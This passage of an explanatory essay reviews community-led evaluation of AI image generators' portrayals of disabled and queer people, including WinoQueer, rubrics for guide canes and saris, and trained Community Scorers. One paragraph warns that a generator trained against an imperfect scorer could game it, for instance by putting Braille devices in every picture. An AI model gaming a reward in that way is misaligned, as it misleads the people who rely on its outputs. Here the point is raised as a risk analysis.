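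Harms to groups that already suffer from stereotypes may deserve more weight than harms to other groups, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue. That is a good reason to fix a degrading portrayal of blind people before an equally degrading one of accountants, but not to ignore the accountants or accept every remedy that blind people propose.

A group's wishes about its portrayal should carry the most weight when they concern how a model depicts the group by default and have little effect on other people. If people with dwarfism want a request for "a woman with dwarfism at work" to show an office rather than a circus, it is hard to see who would be worse off. Those wishes should carry less weight when other people have more at stake. A historian may need a picture of a nineteenth-century asylum, and a charity may need one of a disabled child in poverty, even if many disabled people are tired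 of such images. The whole public has a stake in sports categories and medical policy, so one group's wishes can't decide what a model tells everyone else about them.

Many of these conflicts are easier to resolve if developers treat defaults and requests separately. A group's preference could decide what a model shows when a prompt doesn't specify, and a user with a legitimate purpose could ask for something else. Raghavan similarly distinguishes between prompting Gemini for football players and prompting it for a particular kind of person. The federal neutrality principle also exempts judgements that the user prompts. Requests would still need limits to prevent abuse, since someone who wants degrading pictures of transgender women will also specify them.

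The distinction would also help some members of the group. The guidelines that Xu and colleagues used list confining people with dwarfism to entertainment roles as a harm. That is a reasonable complaint about a model that rarely shows them in other roles. But the experts labelled one image at a time, and an actor with dwarfism who asks for a picture of themselves on stage should get one.

Separating defaults from requests doesn't help when two groups want different defaults for the same picture. In the South Asian focus groups, most Indian participants overlooked the stereotypes of Dalits. If developers had followed the preferences of Indians as a single group, the pictures might have stayed as they were. It seems better to give the most weight to the people a picture shows, which here means Dalits. Even that fails for a prompt such as "an Indian family", where every caste and region has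 a claim to be shown. A developer would then have to vary the pictures and use something other than preference to decide how often each group appears.

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò (2020) raises a more general objection to letting a group's representatives decide. Táíwò criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. The people who get into the room usually have advantages, such as education and connections, that most of the group lacks. Deferring to them can strengthen an elite within the group while everyone else feels that justice has been done. Táíwò also doubts that suffering by itself makes people wise, and thinks that deference lets others avoid responsibility for getting the answer right.

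Much of the research on portrayal is open to this criticism, because many participants were academics, office-holders or people who already knew about AI. A developer who follows their advice may be following the preferences of people who belong to an affected group but otherwise largely resemble the developer's own staff.

Táíwò doesn't conclude that outsiders should decide instead. Developers are also an elite, and they know less about the lives in question. He would rather people build institutions that get results for those who have no part in the discussion. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents needed the lead removed from their tap water more than they needed deference, and worked with scientists to prove it was there. A comparable project on portrayal would give a community organisation the means to test models itself and to reach members whom nobody has asked. It would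 also keep the developer responsible for the result, so community approval could not excuse a picture that members later found degrading.

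## Turning preferences into datasets, rubrics and automatic scores

Members of a community organisation that tests models itself can discuss a few dozen pictures in an afternoon, but a developer may want to compare several versions of a model on thousands of outputs each. Developers therefore rely on automated tests, which may use fixed sets of test sentences, rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an output), or programs that predict the score a person would give. A community's preferences can affect these tests only after they have been put into one of these forms.

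### Defining first, measuring second

Social scientists have long had to measure vague ideas such as job satisfaction, and some AI researchers have borrowed their procedure. Johnson and colleagues begin with a loose concept, such as whether a picture is appropriate to a culture. Researchers turn that concept into a precise definition (systematisation), then build an instrument that applies the definition, such as a program that checks pictures (operationalisation). They then run the instrument on a model's outputs, and often revise the definition when it proves too hard to apply.

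People can argue about a definition without knowing how the software works. A blind person can say that a guide cane needs a tip at the bottom without knowing how a program would detect one. Participants usually join only at the end, when they judge outputs by a definition someone else wrote. Separating the definition from the measurement also makes a bad score easier to diagnose, because either the definition left something out or the instrument applied a good definition badly.

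### From survey answers to pairs of sentences

Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) used a survey of 295 LGBTQ+ people to build WinoQueer, a test for language models. They asked respondents which stereotypes had harmed them, defining harm to include distress, violence and lost opportunities. Respondents were therefore describing harm they had experienced, mostly from other people, rather than harm they expected from AI. The researchers assumed that a model should not have learned the same stereotypes.

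The researchers read all the answers and reduced them to 182 short phrases, such as "are sinful". They combined these with 11 sentence templates and with lists of names, pronouns and identity terms to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the identity they mention, as in "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful".

To compare the sentences, the researchers looked at how probable a model found the words that both contain:

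score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | context)

Here uᵢ is one of the shared words. For a model that fills in blanks, the context is the rest of the sentence, and for a model that writes from left to right, it is everything before the word. The sum leaves out the identity term, so a sentence doesn't lose points just because "LGBTQ" is a rarer word than "heterosexual". The published formula also multiplies by 100, which doesn't affect the comparison. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotype about LGBTQ+ people scores higher, and the ideal is 50.

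The 20 models tested averaged 66.5, so they favoured the stereotype about twice as often as the alternative. All were small models that developers have since replaced, but the results still show that a single score can be misleading. One version of GPT-2 scored 55.8 overall, which looks close to ideal, but it scored 27 on sentences about transgender people and 97 on those about asexual people.

The average also hid large differences between models when Felkner and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by training 16 of them further on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics. It fell to 49.5, which seems close to the ideal of 50, but half the models scored about 45 or lower and one still scored 70. A model that scores below 50 attaches the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to interpret such scores.

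Some of the pairs also match a common accusation with one that hardly anyone makes. In one pair, the first sentence claims that no one likes transgender people "because they are faking their identity", and the second says the same of cisgender people. A model that had merely learned what people say would assign a higher probability to the first sentence, even if it would never write either one for a user. And since the dataset contains only stereotypes to avoid, a model could score 50 and still write stories that no queer reader would want.

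Most of the human effort went into reading survey answers and picking out the stereotypes. This work is slow and can be distressing, particularly for researchers who belong to the community. In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo could do it instead. They gave the model people's answers from the LGBTQ+ survey and from a new survey of 203 Jewish people. They also built a benchmark of antisemitic stereotypes by hand from the new survey.

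The researchers prompted the model once for each stereotype a human annotator had found in an answer, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. The model's phrases exactly matched the human ones in 5.4% of cases for the LGBTQ+ survey and 18.1% for the Jewish survey. Exact matching is a strict standard, since "are greedy" and "love money" may record the same stereotype, so the researchers also checked the model's phrases for reversed or made-up stereotypes. They found the quality unacceptable and concluded that using the model cancelled many of the benefits of asking a community.

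A current model would probably extract phrases more accurately than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but someone from the community would still need to check its output against the original answers, which would mean reading most of the same painful material.

### From workshops to rubrics

Researchers can ask a community for rules instead of collecting test sentences. Rules can also apply to outputs that nobody has seen yet. STELA, a 2024 project by Bergman and colleagues, used a community-centred approach to draw out norms for AI. Johnson and colleagues cite it as an example of the deliberation that can help a group settle disagreements. They developed their own rubrics for AI-generated pictures from one-hour workshops, which left little time for deliberation.

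Blind and low-vision people in the UK discussed the guide cane and the Braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing Braille. People from Tamil Nadu discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum. People from Kerala discussed the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. Participants said whether each of 10 or 16 pictures could be shown to the public as an example of the object, and why. The researchers separated the visible features people mentioned from their reasons for mentioning them, and turned the features into yes-or-no criteria.

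Participants in all three communities wanted pictures to show an object that would work and that nobody could mistake for something else. The guide cane rubric rules out curved handles and requires a tip and some white on the body. It also rules out wooden walking sticks, because participants were disappointed when a model drew an object used mainly by sighted people. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

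When researchers applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop pictures, the results matched the majority view among participants for over 80% of the pictures. Johnson and colleagues point out that this is a weak check because they had written the rubrics from discussions of the same pictures.

They also asked GPT-4o, a model that accepts text and images, to write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree was close to the community's, but it allowed silk, while participants insisted on cotton. Its Braille notetaker rubric required a screen "for visual feedback", which many notetakers lack because blind users can't see one. Its Mridangam rubric left out the black circular membrane on each drumhead that gives the drum its tone. Its guide cane rubric required the red band of a deafblind person's cane, so an ordinary white cane would have failed.

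Community rubrics can lose information too. Participants consistently preferred notetakers with a Braille keyboard, partly because they want more public investment in accessible technology. But some notetakers have an ordinary keyboard, and the final rubric accepts either kind. A list of minimum requirements can't record a preference between two acceptable options, so a model that never drew a Braille keyboard could still pass.

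### How well a model applied the rubrics

Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image generators. The researcher who had led the work on each rubric applied it by hand, and GPT-4o applied it automatically. The last column of the table, calculated from the researchers' pass rates, shows how often a program would have agreed with the researchers if it had simply failed every picture.

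| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if every picture failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of the pictures, but for five of the six objects, a program that failed every picture would have agreed at least as often, even though it could never find a good one. When most pictures are bad, high overall agreement is easy to reach and is weak evidence that a judge can tell good from bad. GPT-4o passed 17% of the racing boats, although the researcher had found none acceptable.

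Agreement varied widely between criteria. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether Braille dots formed valid cells. It did badly on shapes and spatial arrangements, and on materials that are hard for anyone to identify from a picture. Participants considered many of these criteria very important.

The all-or-nothing rule makes such errors worse. The notetaker rubric has nine criteria. A judge that was right 90% of the time on each one, with independent mistakes, would pass only about 39% of the pictures that met all nine (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

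People also struggled with some of the wording. A second researcher, who had not attended the workshops, applied the guide cane rubric and reached the same verdict as the first on only 64% of the pictures, though agreement was 88% or higher for the other objects. The two also read the rule against "heavy embellishments" on a saree differently. The workshop leader remembered that participants had accepted a patterned border, but the rubric didn't mention this, and the second researcher took the rule to forbid any decoration.

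When people applied the rubrics by hand, they did find specific errors that developers could act on, whereas an overall score would have shown only that the images were wrong. Every Mridangam drum generated by DALL·E 3, Flux and the Stable Diffusion models lacked the black membrane. GPT Image-1's drums failed mainly because the model had added decorative patterns to the body.

### From photographs to a Community Library

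A rubric for a guide cane does not assess how the person holding it is portrayed. Thieme and colleagues wanted communities to define their preferred representation, the way they wish to be portrayed, which involves more than the absence of errors. In early trials among colleagues, people asked about this directly gave abstract answers such as "independence", which an image could depict in almost any way, so the researchers had people start from photographs.

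The project lead at each of the three disability organisations first pinned up about ten photographs and explained what made each a good representation. They then laid out a magazine with a cover and five feature pages, which made them choose the themes that mattered most. After consulting members, each lead gathered about 400 photographs and sorted them into themes and sub-themes. Each collection, called a Community Library, serves as that community's definition of how it wants to be seen.

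The leads of all three organisations chose some of the same themes, such as work, but meant different things by them. The US lead wanted people with dwarfism doing everyday jobs. The lead of the Kenyan organisation for people of short stature wanted leaders such as politicians, but also bartenders and tea pickers. The lead of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments included a blind DJ and a photographer. A developer who only told a model to show disabled people at work would miss most of these differences.

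The framing of a photograph mattered as well as its subject. The US lead recropped a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism on stage to include the audience, who were members of the same community. The wider picture showed people enjoying themselves together and was less likely to suggest that the performers were being exploited.

For each photograph, the lead wrote why it was a good representation and drew labelled boxes around up to five important people, animals or objects. GPT-4o then wrote a prompt based on the photograph and the reason. One photograph shows a blind shop owner in Kenya arranging products with a sighted assistant. The lead wrote that it showed independence and entrepreneurship, and that the systematic arrangement helped the owner remember her stock. The prompt included the assistant, the organised shelves and the point about entrepreneurship.

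The researchers asked for a similar number of photographs in each sub-theme, ideally about 20, so that no topic would dominate a model trained on them. But some topics needed more photographs than others. A few were enough for graduation, while work needed many. The Kenyan library on vision impairment ended up with 13 photographs of farming and 7 of the digital economy. The US lead had to consider roughly 400 types of dwarfism, and one photograph of each would have filled the entire library.

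### Training a scorer

A library of real photographs isn't enough to score AI-generated pictures, because image generators make errors that don't appear in photographs. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes how researchers used the libraries to build automatic scorers. Many of these researchers worked at Microsoft, as did many of the people who made the rubrics and the libraries, so an independent test would be valuable.

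For each community, the researchers drew 100 prompts at random from the library, spread evenly across its themes. They gave each prompt to three image generators of differing quality (Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo), producing 300 pictures. The community lead, whom the organisation had chosen to judge on its behalf, rated each picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

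The generators received extra details from the labelled boxes, but the lead saw only the basic prompt. The researchers wanted the lead to judge how well the picture represented the community, not whether the generator had followed every instruction.

A lead could notice problems that a general test would miss. One picture showed a person of short stature on a stepping stool at a blackboard. Thieme and colleagues report that the Kenyan lead liked the blackboard scene but rated the picture as bad because the person looked like a child in uniform and the stool was easy to fall from. A program that checked only for a stool would have passed the picture.

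The scorer is a function that takes a picture and its prompt and returns a rating:

φ: X × P → S

X stands for the possible pictures, P for the possible prompts and S for the ratings from 1 to 5. Each community gets its own φ, so the researchers never average the preferences of Kenyans and Americans. Training means finding the version of φ whose predictions are least costly on average:

φ* = arg min over φ ∈ Φ of E₍ₓ,ₚ,ᵣ₎ [ L( φ(x, p; C), r ) ]

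r is the lead's rating of picture x with prompt p, and E is the average over the rated pictures. L is the loss, or penalty for a wrong prediction. C is optional extra material from the library, and Φ is the set of versions being considered.

The researchers started from Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small model that accepts text and images, and trained it to produce the rating as a single digit. They used a standard loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct digit. If the lead rated a picture 4 and the model gave "4" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and it rises to about 2.30 if the probability is only 0.1.

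This loss does not depend on how far the wrong ratings are from the lead's rating. When the lead's rating is 4, a model that puts nearly all its probability on 5 has the same loss as one that puts just as much on 1. The researchers accounted for the order of the scale afterwards, by keeping the version of the model that scored highest on weighted kappa.

### Weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance explained earlier, treats every disagreement alike. Quadratic weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost that grows with the square of its size. On a scale with k points, the cost of predicting i when the true rating is j is:

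w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

On a five-point scale, a miss of one point costs 1/16, two points 4/16, three points 9/16 and four points the full 1. So a one-point miss costs a sixteenth as much as a four-point miss. Weighted kappa compares the total cost with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

Suppose a lead gives each of the five ratings to 20 out of 100 pictures, and two scorers each match the lead on 60 pictures. The first scorer swaps the 1s and 2s, so it is off by one point on 40 pictures, and its average penalty is 0.4 × 1/16 = 0.025. The second swaps the 1s and 5s, so it is off by four points on 40 pictures, and its average penalty is 0.4. Ratings matched at random would have an average penalty of 0.25. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.025/0.25 = 0.90 for the first scorer and 1 − 0.4/0.25 = −0.60 for the second. Ordinary kappa is 0.50 for both, even though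 the second scorer gives the worst pictures the top rating and the best pictures the bottom one.

### How closely the scorers matched the leads

For the main test, the researchers wrote 40 short prompts about blindness and low vision, such as "A blind person cooking", and 40 about dwarfism. They ran these on the same three generators, and the leads rated 90 to 120 of the new pictures per community. The prompts were new to the scorers, but the researchers chose themes that overlapped with those of the libraries. The two dwarfism organisations shared a set of prompts, most of which used the word "dwarfism", although the Kenyan lead preferred "people of short stature".

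The researchers compared the scorers with several existing image metrics:

- **CLIPScore** measures how well a picture matches its caption.
- **HPSv2** predicts which pictures people in general find attractive, based on a large number of human comparisons.
- **LLaVAScore** comes from asking a multimodal model to rate the match between picture and text.
- **VQ2** checks a picture by asking questions about it and comparing the answers with the text.
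- **CAIRE** looks up background information to judge cultural relevance.

Most of these metrics don't produce ratings from 1 to 5, so the researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the metric and the lead rank the same picture higher in each pair. A tau of 1 means they always agree, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means they always disagree. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means they agree on three out of four pairs.

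| Metric | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| VQ2 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 without community training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore was nearly useless here. It measures how well an image matches a caption, and a picture of a sad man with a white cane may match "a blind man" perfectly. According to earlier research cited by Thieme and colleagues, similar metrics can also give high scores to outright mistakes, such as a Braille display drawn as a sheet of paper.

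Training Phi-4 on the lead's ratings raised its weighted kappa from about zero to 0.24 for vision impairment, 0.46 for short stature in Kenya and 0.44 for dwarfism in the US. The improvement in tau over the untrained model was statistically significant in all three communities.

The scorers' advantage over LLaVAScore is less certain. They did better in every community, but none of the differences was significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* says in its abstract that the scorers align "significantly better" than other widely used metrics, which is too strong for LLaVAScore.

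Agreement between the scorers and the community leads improved as the researchers used more ratings, and levelled off at around 300. One community, which the researchers do not name, supplied fewer than 300, and its scorer was unreliable. The vision impairment scorer agreed least with its lead. The researchers point to the variety and complexity of that community's preferences, so a lack of data may not be the reason. The lead's inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement, because the scorer's weighted kappa with the lead was 0.24, while the lead's agreement with their own ratings after six months was 0.54.

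### Using a scorer as a filter

An image service could generate several pictures for each request and show the user only those that a scorer rates highly. To simulate this, the researchers kept pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5 and compared them with the leads' own ratings. The untrained model kept 95% to 100% of pictures, whether the leads had rated them high or low. The Community Scorers kept 69% to 90% of those the leads had rated 4 or 5, but only 20% to 50% of those rated 1 or 2.

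Suppose a generator produces 50 good pictures and 50 bad ones. At the favourable end of both ranges, a scorer would keep 45 good pictures and 10 bad ones, so about 18% of the pictures users saw would be bad. At the unfavourable end, it would keep about 35 good and 25 bad, so about 42% would be bad. Both rates are better than the 50% users would see without a filter, but the second could still embarrass a developer who advertised the pictures as community-approved.

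Losing some good pictures matters little when a service can make more in seconds, but it matters more if a developer uses the scorer to select training images, because good pictures of these communities are scarce.

The researchers also suggest using scorers in reward models, which guide an image generator's training. That seems riskier given the scorers' current accuracy. A generator trained to get high scores will learn to produce whatever the scorer wrongly rates highly. For example, if a scorer had learned to associate Braille devices with high ratings, the generator might start putting one in every picture of a blind person.

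The scorers judge one picture at a time, so they can detect harms within a picture (pointwise harms). They can't detect harms that appear only across a set of pictures (distributional harms), because each picture might be good by itself. The researchers say that a full evaluation would need to measure diversity separately.

### One rater and one number

The researchers considered having leads choose the better of two pictures, a common method in AI training. The leads found this difficult. One picture might make a disabled adult look like a child while the other left out the disability, and they couldn't say consistently which was worse. A rating from 1 to 5 let them mark both as very poor.

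Leads could also forgive small errors when giving the overall rating. The Kenyan lead for vision impairment would give a high rating to a picture of a blind learner with their hands on a Braille machine, in an inclusive and recognisably Kenyan classroom, even if the machine was imperfectly drawn. Under the British rubric for a Braille notetaker, one invalid Braille cell is enough to fail a picture. The results differ partly because the Kenyan rating concerns a person's place in the world, while the British rubric concerns an object. A developer who used only one of them would get a very different idea of which errors to fix.

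A scorer trained on one lead's ratings also learns that lead's habits. When the lead for vision impairment rated some pictures again after six months, several ratings went down because the lead now noticed faults, such as a blindfold or a cane that made no sense in the scene. The researchers think the lead had become more discerning. If they are right, the later ratings would have been better training data than the earlier, more lenient ones the scorer learned from.

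### Pictures the leads never saw

Before the leads rated the pictures, disability experts screened them so that the leads wouldn't have to see the worst ones. The experts looked for sexual or violent content, malformed bodies, pictures that left out the disability entirely, and demeaning additions such as a blindfold on a blind person or pointy ears on a person with dwarfism. If a picture was offensive, the researchers tried the same prompt up to ten times. If every attempt failed, they picked one of the ten at random, as long as it wasn't sexual or violent, which may be how a picture with a blindfold reached the lead.

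The screening was considerate, but it left the scorers with few examples of the worst pictures. The researchers warn that the scorers may be unreliable on these pictures and that nobody has validated the scorers as detectors of extreme harm. The filtering test also used screened pictures, so its results don't show what would happen in a service with no human screener.

Ordinary safety filters wouldn't necessarily fill the gap, since the two that Xu and colleagues tested missed blindfolds and similar mistakes. Paid experts could label a separate set of offensive pictures for training, so that community members don't have to look at them.

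### Life as it is and as people want it to be

The libraries contain what each community wants others to see, which isn't always what its members experience. One of the US lead's photographs prompted a discussion of "separation staring", when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. The researchers asked whether AI might instead show a future in which people with dwarfism were fully integrated. The lead was open to this but said she would "still feel validated" if some pictures showed the staring, because it was part of the community's history and was still happening.

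Her answer was about a mixture of pictures, which a score for a single picture can't express. A low rating for pictures of staring would remove them entirely, but a high rating wouldn't stop a model from showing staring all the time. The community would have to say separately how often staring should appear, much as respondents to the 2025 survey did when Ungless and colleagues asked how often stories should mention hardship.

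Aspirations are also difficult to photograph. The Kenyan lead for vision impairment searched online and found only stereotypical pictures, such as a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog, so the organisations took new photographs and asked members for their own. But if no blind Kenyan yet works in a particular profession, the library can't include a photograph of one, although the community might very much like a model to show it.

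The libraries also include less cheerful scenes. One Kenyan prompt describes a visually impaired person with a white cane walking confidently along a narrow, wet street that was not built for them. The scene shows an obstacle without making the person pitiable, which would be hard to specify with a list of banned stereotypes.

### Preferences that change

A scorer reflects a community's preferences only at the time of the ratings, and these preferences were already changing during the project. The Kenyan organisation added farming only after its lead had met blind farmers, so a scorer trained on the first version of its themes would have had no examples of good farming pictures. At the end of the project, the leads still wanted more children and older people, more families, or rarer types of dwarfism in their libraries.

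The scorers learned from the mistakes of three image generators, and newer generators may make different ones, such as drawing Braille correctly but producing subtler stereotypes. Retraining takes little computing, since each scorer needed less than three and a half hours on a single chip. It takes more work to collect another few hundred ratings from the lead and ask members whether they still want the same things.

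An organisation could reduce that work by regularly rating a small sample of new pictures and comparing the ratings with the scorer's predictions. If agreement dropped, either the generators or the preferences must have changed, and the lead's comments would probably show which. The organisation could then decide whether to collect new ratings for the existing themes or consult its members again and revise the library.

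## What taking part costs and whether models change

Every new round of ratings or consultation means more work for people who have usually given a lot already. Thieme and colleagues report that the leads at the three disability organisations worked on their libraries three days a week for three months. The leads found it slow and mentally demanding to keep each collection balanced across its themes. They also enjoyed much of the work, especially the workshops and field trips, and the US lead called having a say "truly a life changing opportunity".

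Thieme and colleagues argue that the meaning people find in such work should count for more than the hours it takes. Their argument is fair for leads who volunteered and whose organisations received money, but less convincing for members who help because their organisation asked them to.

### Repeated requests to small groups

Researchers can run out of people to ask in a small group. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature has just over 600 members, and its lead consulted 57 people. Ten projects of that size would need nearly the whole membership if each consulted different people.

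Researchers often go back to the same people. After building the libraries, the project leads each rated up to about 400 AI-generated pictures. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) then interviewed each lead for about 90 minutes, gave them a 90-minute webinar on data licensing and spent another hour with each of them drafting a licence. Returning to people who know the project saves a lot of explaining, but it also gives one person more of the work and influence, and the US lead worried about leading "my community astray".

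An organisation can protect its members from some requests. The US organisation's board votes on whether to join a major outside project. Someone who answers open calls on social media has to decide alone each time.

Distress is harder to limit. Thieme and colleagues cite warnings that having marginalised people search for offensive output can become exploitative, so they asked for good pictures. Bad experiences came up anyway, but the leads chose when to discuss them. The disability experts who screened out the worst AI-generated pictures for the leads had to look at those pictures themselves.

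### Photographs that identify people

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes the Community Libraries as sensitive photographs of identifiable people, including children. The labels that make the photographs useful for AI also reveal more about the people in them. The US lead labelled each person's age, gender, race or culture, and type of dwarfism. There are around 400 types, some very rare, so people in the community might recognise a person from the label alone.

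Members asked the leads whether someone could use their pictures for bullying, and whether their faces might be recognisable in a model's output. Their fears had some basis. The Kenyan lead for vision impairment told Choksi and colleagues that people had turned pictures of disabled people into memes. Others have used AI to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content.

Consent becomes complicated when several people appear in one photograph. The same lead and the members agreed to leave out pictures that showed strangers and to ask any relatives or friends who appeared for consent. For pictures of children, the lead went through schools to get guardians' approval. The US lead avoided the problem by asking adults to donate photographs from their own childhoods.

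The organisations published the libraries on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, and they decide who may access them. They can keep out anonymous strangers, but they can't recover copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who controls the data

Choksi and colleagues offered the organisations two standard licences from Creative Commons, a widely used system of copyright permissions. The first gives up all rights, while the second lets anyone reuse and change the material, even for profit, as long as they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. All three leads chose the second and added their own conditions.

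| Organisation | Main restrictions | Concern behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | No modification, pornography, surveillance or use without credit | Protecting children; pictures taken out of context |
| Short stature, Kenya | No facial recognition, policing or military use, stigmatising content or re-identification | Reuse should reflect how members want to be seen |
| Dwarfism, US | No use by the media, for-profit companies, the drug industry or the entertainment industry | Marketing of "corrective" treatments; circus and costume stereotypes |

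The ban on pharmaceutical use comes from the US organisation's long opposition to the idea that people with dwarfism need to be changed. A general list of harms would probably not have included it.

Some of the conditions conflict with the underlying licence, which permits modification and commercial use, and a dispute could depend on which terms prevail. The US ban on for-profit companies, read literally, also excludes most of the companies that make popular image generators. The organisation therefore keeps control of its photographs but loses the most direct way of changing how those generators portray its members.

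The leads doubted that anyone would enforce the terms. One asked whether they were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would comply, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face was supposed to check. Choksi and colleagues concede that a licence brings no monitoring and no money for enforcement. A careful company can still use the licence to see what it may do, and the organisation can cite it in a complaint. But the organisations' control was limited from the start, because the project had asked them to release their datasets openly before they chose the terms of release.

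Māori speakers in New Zealand kept much firmer control of their data, as Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) describe in *Power to the People?*. Over ten days in 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They refused to share the recordings with companies. Under their rules, any technology built from the data must primarily benefit Māori people, and Māori people must build it.

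A community can build a speech recogniser from 300 hours of recordings, but 400 photographs are too few to train a modern image generator. The community would have to adapt a model that someone else had trained, so it would still depend on that developer even if it owned every photograph.

### Participation and power

For some critics, the main problem is that participation leaves power where it was. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a show of involvement makes an exploitative or already settled project look legitimate. They distinguish three forms of participation:

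- Participation as work is often unpaid and unnoticed, as when people label photographs to pass a website's security check.
- Participation as consultation means short projects that end when the designers have what they need.
- Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides.

Sloane and colleagues want people to be able to consent to the work, opt out of it and be paid for it. They doubt that a company can achieve the third form, because companies profit by selling one product in many settings and partnerships need constant attention in each. By their standards, the work with the disability organisations came fairly close to partnership, since it continued over several studies and the organisations kept their data. But the organisations had no control over any image generator.

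Birhane and colleagues add that companies can profit from work that volunteers do for their own communities. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined a project on machine translation for African languages. The project produced tests for translating English into 39 of these languages. A company could use those tests to improve a commercial product and give nothing back.

They also argue that participation organised by a private company can't replace democratic decisions, including those on disputed topics such as who competes in which sports category.

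Birhane and colleagues point out that many benefits of participation, such as confidence and new knowledge, are gradual and hard to measure, so a simple cost-benefit analysis may wrongly treat the effort as wasted. This is a good defence of a workshop that taught its participants something, but it does not excuse a lack of evidence about how models portray people, because anyone can count how often a model draws a Braille device correctly.

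A bias bounty rewards outsiders for finding harmful behaviour in an AI system, much as software companies reward people who find security flaws. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) reports on a workshop about how queer people would want such bounties to work. Participants were asked to extend an existing list of harms to cover queer people with other marginalised identities, find the harms of a particular system, and rethink the format of bounties. The workshop probably missed people who were not comfortable being seen in queer spaces.

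A company that runs a bounty usually decides which system to open, which findings count and whether to fix anything. A community organisation could run its own bounty, with its own categories, and publish the results, but it would still need the developer to change the model.

### What a community can decide about a general-purpose model

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that general-purpose models put a limit on participation, which they call the "participatory ceiling". When developers build a system for one purpose, such as distributing donated food, they can work out whom it affects and ask those people what it should do. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so nobody can say in advance who should be consulted or about what.

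Suresh and colleagues reviewed how the public already contributes to generative AI models and found that none of these ways gave people much influence. People who compare pairs of outputs for training can only adjust a model that already exists. People who vote on rules for a model's behaviour have more to discuss, but no say over whether the company builds it or what other data goes into it.

One proposal is to involve people closer to where the AI is used. For example, patients and clinicians might agree on shared standards and data for reproductive health, and the people affected by a particular fertility chatbot could then shape it. Each project could build on the shared standards and data instead of starting from scratch.

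The argument applies to only part of the problem of portrayal. A white cane drawn with a curved handle is wrong in a textbook, an advertisement or a film poster, so blind people can usefully correct it without knowing how anyone will use the picture. But whether a picture should show people staring at a woman with dwarfism depends on its use. It might suit a lesson about prejudice but not a holiday brochure. Communities could settle facts about devices and bodies for all uses of a model, and leave choices like this to projects with a known audience.

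Young (2025), who also worked on the 2024 paper, observes in the Tech Policy Press essay *Participatory AI?* that people asked to help improve an existing product have little chance to question its premise. She also criticises large public forums, which can include thousands of people but tend to produce abstract opinions and dilute the concerns of those with most at stake. She would start with the people most likely to be harmed. Their advice won't represent everyone, but it should be specific enough to act on.

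### Who benefits from a better picture

A community might help to improve a model and gain very little. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) give an invented example in *Provocation*. Thuy, a cultural activist in Vietnam, labels photographs of Vietnamese objects for a technology company, which pays her once and keeps the data and the model. The company then charges for access to the improved image generator, so Thuy's neighbours have to pay for accurate pictures of their own culture, if their internet connections are good enough to use the service.

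Better pictures could even leave Thuy's community worse off. A textbook publisher that used to pay Vietnamese advisers might decide it no longer needs them. Someone who wanted to impersonate Vietnamese people, or make violent or sexual pictures of them, would have a better tool. Dalal and colleagues also cite media scholars who find that appearing in the media more often does not by itself improve a group's material circumstances.

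Thieme and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that media portrayals of disabled people influence their access to education and work. Both sides could be right. In an invented example, a Kenyan parent who sees blind pupils using digital Braille might be more willing to send a blind child to school, but the child also needs a school with the equipment. The example illustrates how benefits might fail to reach people, but not how often this happens.

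Dalal and colleagues still support participation, and two of them, Dalal and Johnson, later worked on the community rubrics for canes, drums and sarees. The group wants researchers to tell participants which benefits to expect and what would have to happen before those benefits arrive. By that standard, a researcher would mislead a blind participant by promising that a workshop will improve AI pictures of blind people, but could promise to send the findings to a developer and report the reply.

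### Research about Black communities

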